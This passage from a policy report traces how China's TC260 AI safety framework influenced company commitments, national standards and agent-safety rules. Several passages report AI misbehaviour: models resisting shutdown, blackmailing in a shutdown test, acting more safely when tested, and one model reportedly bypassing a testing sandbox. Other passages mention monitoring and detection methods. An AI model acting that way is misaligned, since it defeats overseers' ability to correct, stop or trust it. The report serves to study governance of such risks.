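Another possible source is the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which China endorsed. In it, governments warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Tsinghua and Alibaba refer to the summit, and they also call preventing loss of control and misuse the central international issue. Their reference list includes *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and others. Since Xue was a co-author, the Tsinghua institute had little need to learn about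 extreme risks from TC260.

Governments went into more detail at Seoul. The law firm Freshfields reports that a ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU gave two examples of severe risk: AI that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight. China did not join the statement.

### TC260's own clause of February 2024

The closest forerunner of version 1.0 was TC260's own *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), released on 29 February 2024. Under one clause of its general provisions, service providers should pay close attention to long-term risks. They should be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and focus on its possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

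Companies had a strong reason to know TC260-003. It supports the Interim Measures, and a provider that files a generative AI service with the regulator is supposed to assess the service's safety as it prescribes and submit the results. Chinese developers had completed 117 model filings by April 2024, according to Tsinghua and Alibaba. Many of those filings must have begun before the final text appeared, but developers who filed later would have been able to use it.

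Several had also helped draft it. TC260 lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Zhipu, SenseTime, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, iFlytek and Baichuan among the drafting organisations. The list doesn't show who proposed the clause on long-term risks, or whether every participant cared about it. But these firms had helped draft a text that covered self-replication more than six months before version 1.0, so they could have used the word later without consulting the framework.

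The clause had little practical force. The assessments in TC260-003 cover training data, generated content and the questions a model should refuse to answer. No assessment heading covers self-replication or self-modification, so a company could probably complete its filing without testing for either. The instruction to pay attention is also so vague that almost any internal discussion would satisfy it.

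Of the three abilities listed in the TC260-003 clause, only self-replication appears in version 1.0's sentence on uncontrollable AI. So if a company wrote in early 2025 about AI deceiving its users, what it wrote was closer to TC260-003 or foreign research than to the framework.

### Old phrases and new ones

The table compares the main phrases with the earlier texts. The last column gives their value as evidence that a company used version 1.0.

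| Phrase or idea | Earlier text | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (失控), including catastrophic consequences | Tsinghua and Alibaba, summer 2024 | None |
| AI always under human control | Ethical norms, 2021; Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None |
| Abuse and malicious use (滥用、恶用) | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None |
| Management by level of risk | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None |
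| Self-replication | TC260-003, February 2024 | None on its own |
| Malware; biological and chemical weapons | TC260-003, February 2024 | None |
| Misuse, abuse and malicious use as a set of three (误用、滥用、恶用) | Only parts of the set | Some |
| Inherent and application risks (内生、应用) as a pair | A similar division under other names | Some |
| Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons together | Only biological and chemical weapons | Some |
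| Resources, self-replication, self-awareness, power and seizure of control, in that order | Only self-replication | Strong |

The rows marked "some" are the least certain. A 2023 or 2024 white paper by Tencent, Ant Group or the security company 360 might contain one of these combinations, which would lower that combination's value. The names of the families need particular caution, because Chinese security researchers may have written about 内生 and 衍生 risks of AI before TC260 did, and a company with its own research institute could have taken the terms from their work.

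The five-step sequence keeps its value as a marker, because neither Alibaba's paper nor TC260-003 includes self-awareness among the dangers.

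## Companies as drafters of the framework and its standards

Some of the companies that might have borrowed from the framework also helped write it. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0. Many more companies worked on related standards. TC260 lists 23 companies, including DeepSeek and Baidu, as drafters of its 2025 national standard on generative AI services. Wording that appears in both Alibaba's and TC260's documents may therefore have originated with Alibaba.

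The standards also make the framework's concerns testable. A company can agree with a warning about loss of control without changing anything, but it either passes or fails a numerical requirement. Until 2026, numerical requirements mostly covered content and data.

### Which companies helped with each version

Evidence that companies helped draft the framework is weakest for version 1.0. The title page of the English edition lists only TC260 as author. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 gathered input from across the AI community and sought consensus, to make the framework practical and widely acceptable to industry, but doesn't name any contributor. Companies probably had some influence on the 2024 text, but it is hard to attribute any of it to a particular firm.

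For version 2.0, the CAC's announcement mentions companies without naming them, and Lin says only that they were "leading enterprises". Sheehan and Singer describe an acknowledgements section that lists the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research labs, universities, and companies "including Alibaba and Huawei". The word "including" suggests that there were other companies.

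The preface to version 3.0 again mentions companies (行业企业) without naming them, as does the official notice on Xinhuanet (新华网). But TC260 included acknowledgements in both languages, and the Chinese list takes up one page. According to an opinion column in OhmyNews, 26 research institutes, universities and companies were behind this version. That figure is less reliable than an official one, but 26 names would fit on one page.

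The evidence that a company worked on the framework is thus strongest for Alibaba and Huawei. A credit in one of TC260's standards doesn't show that DeepSeek or Baidu worked on the framework, because the drafting groups differ between documents.

### What a drafting credit is worth

Staff at a credited company could presumably read drafts, object to wording and learn in advance what TC260 was going to recommend. The company also agreed at least to let TC260 print its name. A firm that dismissed the idea that AI could escape human control would have had a reason to stay away, although it might have cared more about a good relationship with the regulator.

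A credit does not show how much a company contributed. One firm may have drafted whole passages while another sent an employee to a single meeting, and both would be listed. The people involved may also have come from a policy or legal department, and the engineers who write the company's model reports might never have read the framework. A credit is therefore not evidence that the firm uses TC260's vocabulary in its own work.

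Alibaba's case shows how hard it is to tell who influenced whom. Its summer 2024 paper with Tsinghua grouped loss of control with malicious use and abuse (失控、恶用和滥用), and version 3.0's principle on loss of control has the same three words. Alibaba might have brought the combination to TC260 when it worked on version 2.0, but the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 already had two of the three, so Alibaba and TC260 could both have drawn on that. Alibaba can't have taken the combination from the framework, because TC260 had not yet published it when the paper came out.

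Some passages in version 3.0 suit the commercial interests of Chinese technology companies:

- Among the inherent risks, TC260 lists certain countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Huawei, which has been under US export restrictions for years, has an obvious stake in that item.
- In an item on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Alibaba, which publishes open Qwen models, would have no reason to object. The same item does admit that users can remove the safeguards of an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy.
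- According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, with conditions for exemption from liability.

One would expect these passages whether companies had influenced the text or merely agreed with it, so they do not prove lobbying. Opposition to export controls is government policy, Beijing has generally supported open models, and the CAC has its own reasons to let companies experiment.

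The framework's box on models that resist shutdown and deceive evaluators is better evidence that the framework drew on material from industry. TC260 cites industry reports (业界相关报道) as its source for those incidents. The reports could be foreign or Chinese, but companies were evidently a source for the framework's account of loss of control.

*全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), a Fudan University report by Yao Xu and colleagues, attributes companies' considerably larger part in making policy and designing standards worldwide to their control of key resources in model development, computing power and data. Yao and colleagues think this trend may make governance more efficient but also blur who is responsible for what.

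Companies can also start with group standards, which an industry association adopts for its members. Tang Ning, an executive director of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told 央广网 that industry bodies can bring users and security vendors together to write group standards, and then industry or even national standards. A company could get its own wording into a national standard this way without contributing to the framework.

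### From guidance to standards

The prefix on a Chinese national standard shows its legal weight. GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards are recommended, and GB/Z documents are guidance. The framework has no such prefix because it is only a technical document of TC260. A recommended standard can still be hard to avoid if a regulator uses it to decide whether to accept a service.

The table lists the main texts that followed the framework or developed alongside it.

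| Text | Legal status | Companies credited | Loss of control and weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System V1.0, January 2025 | Draft plan | Sheehan and Singer name none | A map of standards, with no tests of its own |
| Labelling of AI-generated content, 2025 | Mandatory standard | Sheehan and Singer name none | Concerned with the origin of content |
| GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025 | Recommended standard that supports filing | 23 | Pass marks for data and content |
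| Risk-grading standard, call for drafters in September 2025 | Planned national standard | Open call | Grades applications partly by how intelligent the system is |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint policy of three government bodies | Reuters names none | Names operational loss of control and asks for ways to stop agents |
| Agent safety standard, 2026 | Mandatory once issued; in drafting | Reuters names none | Depends on the final text |

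Companies could use TC260's draft plan of January 2025, the AI Safety Standards System V1.0, to see which technical rules were coming, but it placed no duties on them. Sheehan and Singer cite the plan and the labelling standards that took effect in 2025 as the start of turning the framework into binding rules.

These two examples are weaker evidence than they appear. The plan covered current standards as well as future ones, and it can't have caused work already under way. The Interim Measures of 2023 also already required providers to label generated images and video, so the CAC would have needed a labelling standard even if TC260 had never written a framework.

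Visible or hidden labels make it harder to pass off a synthetic video as genuine, which helps against fraud and disinformation. They do not prevent a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, or an AI agent from ignoring an instruction to stop. Labelling was a comparatively easy part of the framework to turn into a rule, because an inspector can check whether a label is there.

### The national standard for generative AI services

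The most detailed evidence comes from GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The Chinese authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. TC260 had published a draft, based on TC260-003, in May 2024, four months before version 1.0 of the framework. The standard therefore developed more alongside the framework than from it.

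TC260 wrote the standard mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation. It is a recommended standard, but regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference, so a company preparing a filing has good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

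#### The drafters

TC260 lists 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies. They include:

- large technology groups such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and the short-video company Kuaishou
- model developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, ModelBest and iFlytek
- security companies such as Qihoo 360, Sangfor and Topsec
- firms that mainly sell other things, such as the computer maker Lenovo, the phone maker Oppo, the telecoms operator China Mobile and Beike, a property platform.

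The first six names on the list are public institutes, laboratories and universities, including CNCERT/CC, which organised version 2.0 of the framework, in second place. Baidu, in seventh, is the first company. If the order reflects how much each body contributed, as it often does in Chinese standards, companies joined a group that others led. TC260 also names the individual drafters but not their employers, so readers can't tell from the list which company worked on which clause.

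Of the eight companies named earlier as drafters of TC260-003, five are on the new list: Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and iFlytek. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory in Seoul in May 2024, are not. Tencent, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, are also absent. Their absence is weak evidence about their attitude to safety, since a company can follow a standard it did not help to write.

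#### What a provider has to test

The numerical requirements begin with training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a provider takes a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the provider may not use the source. The provider samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. TC260 defines this information mainly by 29 of the 31 types of risk listed in an appendix on training data and generated content.

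A second pass mark requires at least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs to be free of all 31 types of risk, so up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 could fail. The rule covers the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can still catch some of the failures with a filter.

Such a pass mark makes sense for common, minor faults but is poorly suited to rare, catastrophic ones. A model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon in one answer out of 1,000 could still pass easily if only the overall rate counted. The problem is more basic for loss of control, because a model's answers to test questions may reveal little about what it would do with access to other computers.

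Other requirements relate more closely to the framework's concerns about misuse. Providers must regularly inspect models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave differently) and fix any they find. They must audit the software components they use. They must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others.

The last of these rules could work against the framework's concern about weapons. A provider should refuse a terrorist who asks openly for a bomb recipe, but a careful user could split the task into ordinary chemistry questions, none obviously extreme, and a provider that follows the rule literally would have to answer each one. TC260 presumably wanted to stop chatbots from refusing too much, which is a real problem for users, but version 2.0's warning about "loss of control" over weapons knowledge is about just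 this kind of gradual acquisition.

The rules on data have a similar gap. The framework recommends excluding weapons data from training, while the national standard calls for providers to filter out illegal and unhealthy information. A lawful microbiology textbook would probably pass that filter, even if it were very useful to someone with bad intentions.

#### What happened to the clause on long-term risks

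The clause in TC260-003 on self-replication and other long-term risks was in the general provisions. The national standard has no general provisions chapter and goes straight from definitions to training data. Its rules on training data, model training and model output include no test for self-replication, deception or resistance to shutdown.

CSET notes that the final text describes best practices in much more detail than the earlier draft. CSET's examples are procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. TC260 expanded on what it could already specify. Privacy lawyers and content moderators have had years to develop workable checks, whereas there was much less agreement in early 2025 about how to measure a model's tendency to escape control.

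The filing system is another likely reason. Regulators designed it for public services that influence opinion, and the standard supports it. A clause on self-replication would have been out of place in a filing for a customer-service chatbot, and drafters such as Beike and Oppo would have had little use for it. Whatever the reason, DeepSeek's or MiniMax's name on this standard is evidence that the company worked on content and data security, not that it endorsed the framework's concern about loss of control.

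### A standard for grading risk

The planned risk-grading standard is a stronger example of the framework leading to a standard, because TC260 called for drafters only ten days after introducing the grading method in version 2.0.

SESEC gives the title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "application" fits a method that depends so much on how people use a system. The method could cover loss of control through its intelligence factor, because a more autonomous system might receive a higher grade. But a general model would be awkward to grade before anyone had put it to a particular use, even if it had dangerous abilities. Yao and colleagues describe China's overall approach as similarly based on applications, with separate rules or guidelines for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, humanlike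 chatbots and agents.

Companies have more at stake in this standard than in a list of principles. If a higher risk grade brings stricter duties, where the standard draws the line between "considerable" and "major" risk could cost a company a good deal of money. A cloud provider with millions of users would want scale to count for less in the grading, while a small firm that sells software to power stations would want it to count for more. The open call let interested companies try to influence those boundaries from the start.

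TC260 also wants regulators in each sector to adapt the method to their own field before it reaches developers. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather high-level and bureaucratic. A year after the call, the grading principles were still in an appendix to version 3.0. Banks and hospitals may eventually encounter them in their own industries' rules.

### The 2026 policy and standard on agents

The May 2026 policy is the first text in this series whose reported duties directly address AI that behaves in ways its operators did not intend. It lists operational loss of control as a risk, and Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself.

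Its legal status is between that of the framework and a binding regulation. Reuters calls it a policy, rules and, in another version of the report, joint guidelines. Three government bodies back it, which gives it more weight than a TC260 technical document. But "improve" is a soft requirement, and Reuters mentions no pass mark or penalty.

The phrase "operational loss of control" is also broader than it sounds. It would cover both an agent that deletes the wrong files because of a software fault and one that deliberately evades its operator. The other risks Reuters lists are data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, which are all ordinary matters for a security team, and the list does not include weapons misuse.

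Even so, an evaluator could test these duties more easily than a general principle about human control. In a hypothetical test, a company might give an agent a routine task in an isolated environment, along with access it is not allowed to use, and measure how long staff take to notice and stop the agent if it uses that access. The test would work whether the agent had misread its instructions or was trying to avoid supervision. This probably helps regulators, who can require a company to be able to stop an agent without first settling what the agent "wanted".

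Some standards work on agents is further along. OhmyNews mentions GB/Z 185-2026, a guidance document on agent identity. An identity helps investigators trace an action to an agent and to whoever deployed it. It helps less in stopping an agent that is already doing harm, although an operator needs to identify the agent before withdrawing its permissions.

#### The mandatory standard

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the mandatory standard on agent safety China has begun drafting would be the first of its kind in the world. Companies would find it much harder to ignore than the framework. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products once the rules took effect.

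How well the standard guards against loss of control will depend on whether it includes tests that a badly behaved agent can fail. Such tests might have to catch behavior like that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which bypassed a UK AI Security Institute testing sandbox in August 2026, according to researchers cited by Reuters. A requirement to run agents in a sandbox would be of little use in such a case unless someone also checked that the sandbox contained them.

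It is also unclear who would do the checking. The US developer Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this. Reuters reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside evaluators and security researchers testing open models. A company that chooses and pays its own assessor has some room to choose a lenient one. This makes the follow-up checks by regulators, which officials described when they presented version 3.0, very important.

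Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to compile version 3.0, told 央广网 in September 2026 that China urgently needs regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Under GB/T 45654-2025, providers were already supposed to filter their training data and look for backdoors. If regular tests for these familiar problems are still missing ten months after the standard took effect, a routine test of whether an agent resists shutdown will probably not come soon.

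## Joint safety commitments signed by Chinese AI companies

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed six promises about managing the risks of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which contains the promises, appeared 15 weeks after version 1.0 of the framework. That left time to borrow from the framework, but the commitments do not cite it, and the two texts overlap mostly on ordinary data and infrastructure security. A revision in July 2025 added a sentence on the abuse of AI but removed the only reference to AI that might be uncontrollable.

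### Who signed and who wrote the text

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, serves as its secretariat. The 17 companies were:

- the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance, the last through its cloud business Volcano Engine
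- the language-model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the older AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm
- the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary
- the security company 360.

AGORA's English copy translates some of these names literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", so a search for the usual English names would miss three of the most important developers.

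At least ten of the signatories, or their subsidiaries, also helped draft the 2025 national standard on generative AI services. Zhipu, SenseTime, Tencent and ByteDance signed the commitments but did not help draft the standard, so their signing is a separate sign of interest in safety work. Moonshot is not listed as a signatory or as a drafter of the standard.

CAICT researched, drafted and published the commitments through the AIIA, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a guide to AI safety governance for industry. A signature therefore shows that a company accepted wording it did not write and might not have chosen. Even if CAICT had copied whole sentences from version 1.0, that would show a state institute taking up the framework with the consent of 17 firms.

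Companies also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to runaway AI. The AIIA had proposed a joint pledge on self-discipline in May 2019, with phrases such as "secure/safe and controllable", according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this could have signed in 2024 mainly to stay close to future rules.

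### The six promises beside version 1.0

The table compares each promise with the nearest passage in version 1.0.

| Promise of December 2024 | Nearest passage in version 1.0 | In version 1.0 but not in the promise |
|---|---|---|
| I. Appoint a safety leader and team, set risk baselines, take precautions with open-source releases, manage risk over the whole life cycle | Developers, providers and users each assume their responsibilities throughout the process | Registration of systems above a certain computing capacity |
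| II. Have experts red-team models (attack them to find faults) before release or update | Testing and assessment based on risk levels | Attention to cyberattack and weapons |
| III. Protect training and operational data, detect data poisoning | Risks of poisoned and leaked data | Exclusion of weapons data from training |
| IV. Monitor infrastructure, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Tracking and repair of flaws in software and hardware | Supply cut-offs caused by export restrictions |
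| V. Disclose capabilities, fields of use, limitations and risks | Disclosure of capacities, application scenarios and risks | Clear labels on AI output |
| VI. Research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" | AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" | Self-replication, self-awareness, seizure of control |

Promise V is the closest match in wording, but it is weak evidence of borrowing. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 also called for transparency about what models can and cannot do, and the Interim Measures already required providers to make their services more transparent.

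Any borrowing from version 1.0 must have been selective. Like version 1.0, Promise III covers poisoned data and leaks of private information, but it omits the most specific measure TC260 had recommended against weapons misuse, which was to exclude weapons data. None of the six promises mentions weapons or people using AI to attack computer systems, and the word "misuse" does not appear at all.

Promise II has a similar gap. Red teams for large models are to concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking whether its model gives bad medical advice, without testing whether it would help someone make a nerve agent.

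Loss of control comes up only in promise VI, where the signatories commit to no more than studying "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied intelligence, such as robots. CAICT may have taken this combination from version 1.0, which lists both discrimination and uncontrollable AI as ethical risks. The resemblance is slight, though, and the promise concerns products then coming to market, while TC260 was writing about future AI. A month later, in its draft standards plan, TC260 proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, although Concordia AI found it unclear whether anyone was actively developing it.

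Even the opening of the commitments probably comes from a source other than the Framework. Its warning of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" is almost a translation of a phrase in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 (难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战). Version 1.0 of the Framework has only "various risks and challenges".

Judged by the four grades of uptake, the December text contains no citation of the framework, no division into inherent and application risks, no distinctive TC260 phrase and no measure tied to TC260's advice. AGORA's copy of the text does not include the phrase "alignment checks", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes as part of the signatories' promises. The phrase might suggest a closer match, since it recalls version 1.0's advice on alignment algorithms. But AGORA's copy is probably more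 reliable, because CAICT's Chinese text of July 2025 gives the first five promises almost exactly as AGORA does.

#### Seoul as the more likely model

Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, citing similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and organisational structures, and sometimes identical language. He also thinks China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

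His argument is convincing for most of the text, but less so for promises III and IV. As he notes, the Chinese commitments cover data and infrastructure security more fully than the Seoul text does. These two promises also overlap considerably with version 1.0. TC260 may therefore have had some influence on them, but not necessarily through the framework. It had already dealt with training data in TC260-003, and seven of the eight companies named earlier as drafters of that document signed the commitments.

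CAICT left out the threshold of intolerable risk, the central idea of the Seoul commitments. The Chinese signatories promise only to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and do not say what they will do if a model fails to meet them.

CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a guide to AI risk governance published the same month, described the Seoul signatories' stricter promise to pause development and deployment when risks become too great. It also advised companies to consider delaying or cancelling a deployment if a high-priority risk would have serious effects and could not soon be reduced. CAICT did not put this advice into the commitments. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it embraced AI.

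### The revision of July 2025

CAICT led the release of a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It has seven promises instead of six. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and research institutes, announced in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

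Anyone searching company documents for citations could confuse the new title with two similar ones. The July text is a 人工智能安全承诺框架 (AI safety commitments framework), while TC260's is a 人工智能安全治理框架 (AI safety governance framework). CAICT also has an older 人工智能安全框架 (AI safety framework) from 2022. A company that refers only to "the AI safety framework" could mean any of the three, so readers would need the full title or the issuing body to tell which one it meant.

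#### More on misuse, less on loss of control

The first five promises are nearly the same as in December. CAICT rewrote the sixth, removing the sentence on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The companies now promise to assess the abuse (滥用) of AI in frontier fields and prevent its potential abuse in high-risk scenarios (高危场景).

The revision therefore strengthened the commitments on misuse and weakened those on loss of control. The word 失控 (loss of control) does not appear in the Chinese text, and a company that follows the wording has nothing specific to do about this risk. CAICT may have thought that the new heading of promise VI, on preventing risks in frontier fields, still covered AI that escapes human control.

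Zhang and colleagues read the new sentence as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Version 1.0 offers some support for this reading, because TC260 calls the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction a high-risk application scenario there. The new sentence is closer to the framework's wording on misuse than anything else in either set of commitments. But CAICT did not name any weapon, and a bank could reasonably take "high-risk scenarios" to mean fraud.

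The July text appeared just over seven weeks before TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September, so the new sentence cannot have come from the published version. People at CAICT might have seen a draft, or learned of its contents from Alibaba or Huawei, which worked on version 2.0 and had signed the December commitments. But the July text contains none of version 2.0's distinctive phrases, such as loss of control over weapons knowledge. Its concern with abuse can be explained without any knowledge of version 2.0, because version 1.0 and the Global AI Governance Initiative both already covered abuse.

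In promise VII, the companies commit to joining international discussions, sharing experience of managing risks and helping people learn to use AI. The promise includes the phrase "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), which TC260 used in version 1.0 for unequal access to AI between regions, listed as an ethical risk. The shared phrase is poor evidence of borrowing, because narrowing this divide was also on the agenda of the meeting where CAICT presented the commitments. Promise VII otherwise matches the framework only in its general support for cooperation and shared best practices.

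AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) says the additions put only marginally more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. That seems fair, especially since CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The network was evidently willing to discuss such thresholds in February, but five months later it did not include them in the commitments meant for companies.

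#### The five further signatories

According to Zhang and colleagues, five companies that had not signed the December commitments signed the July text. CAICT's January 2026 guide gives a total of 22 signatories, which is consistent with 17 in December plus these five. But the guide counts all 22 as signatories of the December commitments, possibly because CAICT keeps one list for both texts. Neither source names the five companies, so it isn't yet possible to tell which vocabulary, if any, they adopted.

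DeepSeek's status is also uncertain. It was the best-known of the first signatories, but AI Frontiers reports that it was absent from the second round. If CAICT keeps a single list, though, DeepSeek would not have needed to sign again. CnAISDA's text also names the network's members as the initiators, and Concordia AI's list of founding members includes no companies. CAICT's announcement mentions "signatory companies" but does not list them. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

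### What the companies disclosed and what CAICT tested

CAICT followed up on the December commitments by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. Concordia AI reports that CAICT encouraged signatories to share their methods of evaluating risk and referred them to two American companies' frontier safety frameworks as examples, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

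According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025. These covered all six promises and included team structures, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency procedures. Only 17 companies had signed at first, so if all 18 were signatories, at least one had joined later. The companies averaged about 2.4 practices each, compared with six if each had reported one practice per promise.

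CAICT's 2026 guide does not list the 43 practices, but it elsewhere describes work by several signatories. China Mobile issued internal guidance on AI risks. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI components for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform for flaws such as unauthorised access. These measures are useful and fit the promises on management and infrastructure. However, any competent security department would be expected to take similar steps, and CAICT does not connect any of them with the TC260 framework.

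CAICT also published figures from its own tests. Language models made up information in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30 percent. The guide gives no results by company, so the figures don't show how individual signatories performed. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, developed with more than 30 organisations, has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It covers forbidden content, data security and social ethics, and the 2025 edition adds a category for frontier risks.

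In November 2025, CAICT came closer to testing signatories on misuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, it evaluated 15 code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. TC260 had raised a similar concern in version 1.0, but it is just as common in the risk frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers that CAICT also referred to. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, without publishing the results.

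#### Whether the promises mean much

There are good reasons to doubt that the commitments changed what companies did. A state institute wrote the text, the companies signed as a group, and nobody can penalise a firm that breaks the commitments. Several signatories also had relevant tools before they signed. CAICT's December 2024 guide described Alibaba's Chinese-language test set for model values, Baidu's deepfake detector and SenseTime's platform for AI governance, so a disclosure made in July 2025 may describe something that the commitments did not cause. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by the time of its article.

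Named companies promised measures that outsiders can look for, such as appointing a safety leader, testing before each release and publishing information about risks. Concordia AI calls the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken, and sees CAICT's follow-up as a sign of serious intent. Singer thinks the industry ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight, since Chinese industry initiatives usually align closely with government priorities.

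The disclosures partly support the more favourable view. Eighteen companies responded within seven months of the signing, which is more than an empty pledge would have produced. But the companies described their own work, and CAICT wrote in January 2026 that future testing could help ensure that disclosures are true and effective. Independent checks would better show whether the signatories kept their promises, but would still reveal little about the framework's influence, because most of the promises concern general risk management, not weapons or AI that escapes control.

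### CAICT's two guides for companies

CAICT's guides of December 2024 and January 2026 are much longer than the pledge, so they are better evidence of the vocabulary used around the signatories. Neither guide cites the TC260 framework. Both group risks into categories that differ slightly from TC260's.

In December 2024, CAICT distinguished inherent safety problems (内生安全), which come from data, models, software and infrastructure, from derivative ones (衍生安全), which arise as people use AI and range from leaks of personal data to job losses and weapons. TC260 made 衍生 the name of a third family of risks nine months later, in version 2.0, so a company's use of the word does not by itself show that it used the framework. A company that writes only of 内生 and 衍生 risks may well be following CAICT, while one that has 应用 (application) as a separate family between them is closer to TC260.

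In this first guide, "loss of control" (失控) mostly means that a system fails. CAICT mentions it alongside wrong decisions as a source of operational risk, and again alongside software errors that arise when one developer modifies another's model. The more alarming sense appears only when CAICT reports the Bletchley Declaration's warning. The guide doesn't mention self-replication or AI that seeks power. Its treatment of weapons is closer to version 1.0. It warns that people may abuse dual-use capabilities (两用物项) related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the example it gives is OpenAI's assessment of o1.

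The guide of January 2026 is much more specific about loss of control. CAICT describes experiments in which models resisted shutdown, deceived people or behaved differently under test:

- OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests by the research group Palisade, although it had received an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario in which it was about to be shut down, in as many as 84 percent of runs.
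- Some reasoning models behaved more safely when they were being tested than in realistic use.

CAICT also suggests ways to detect such behaviour. Testers can disguise a dangerous test as a routine task, or mislead a model about whether it is in training, evaluation or real use. They can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These methods come from foreign companies and research groups, and CAICT does not report that any signatory uses them.

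The second guide echoes TC260's framework in a few places. In a passage on open-source models, CAICT uses all three of the framework's terms for misuse (误用、滥用、恶用), though not together. It also says there that open models make attacks easier, a danger TC260 had added in version 2.0 four months earlier. CAICT's outlook mentions that AI may one day become self-aware, but it does not repeat the sequence that makes version 1.0's wording easy to trace.

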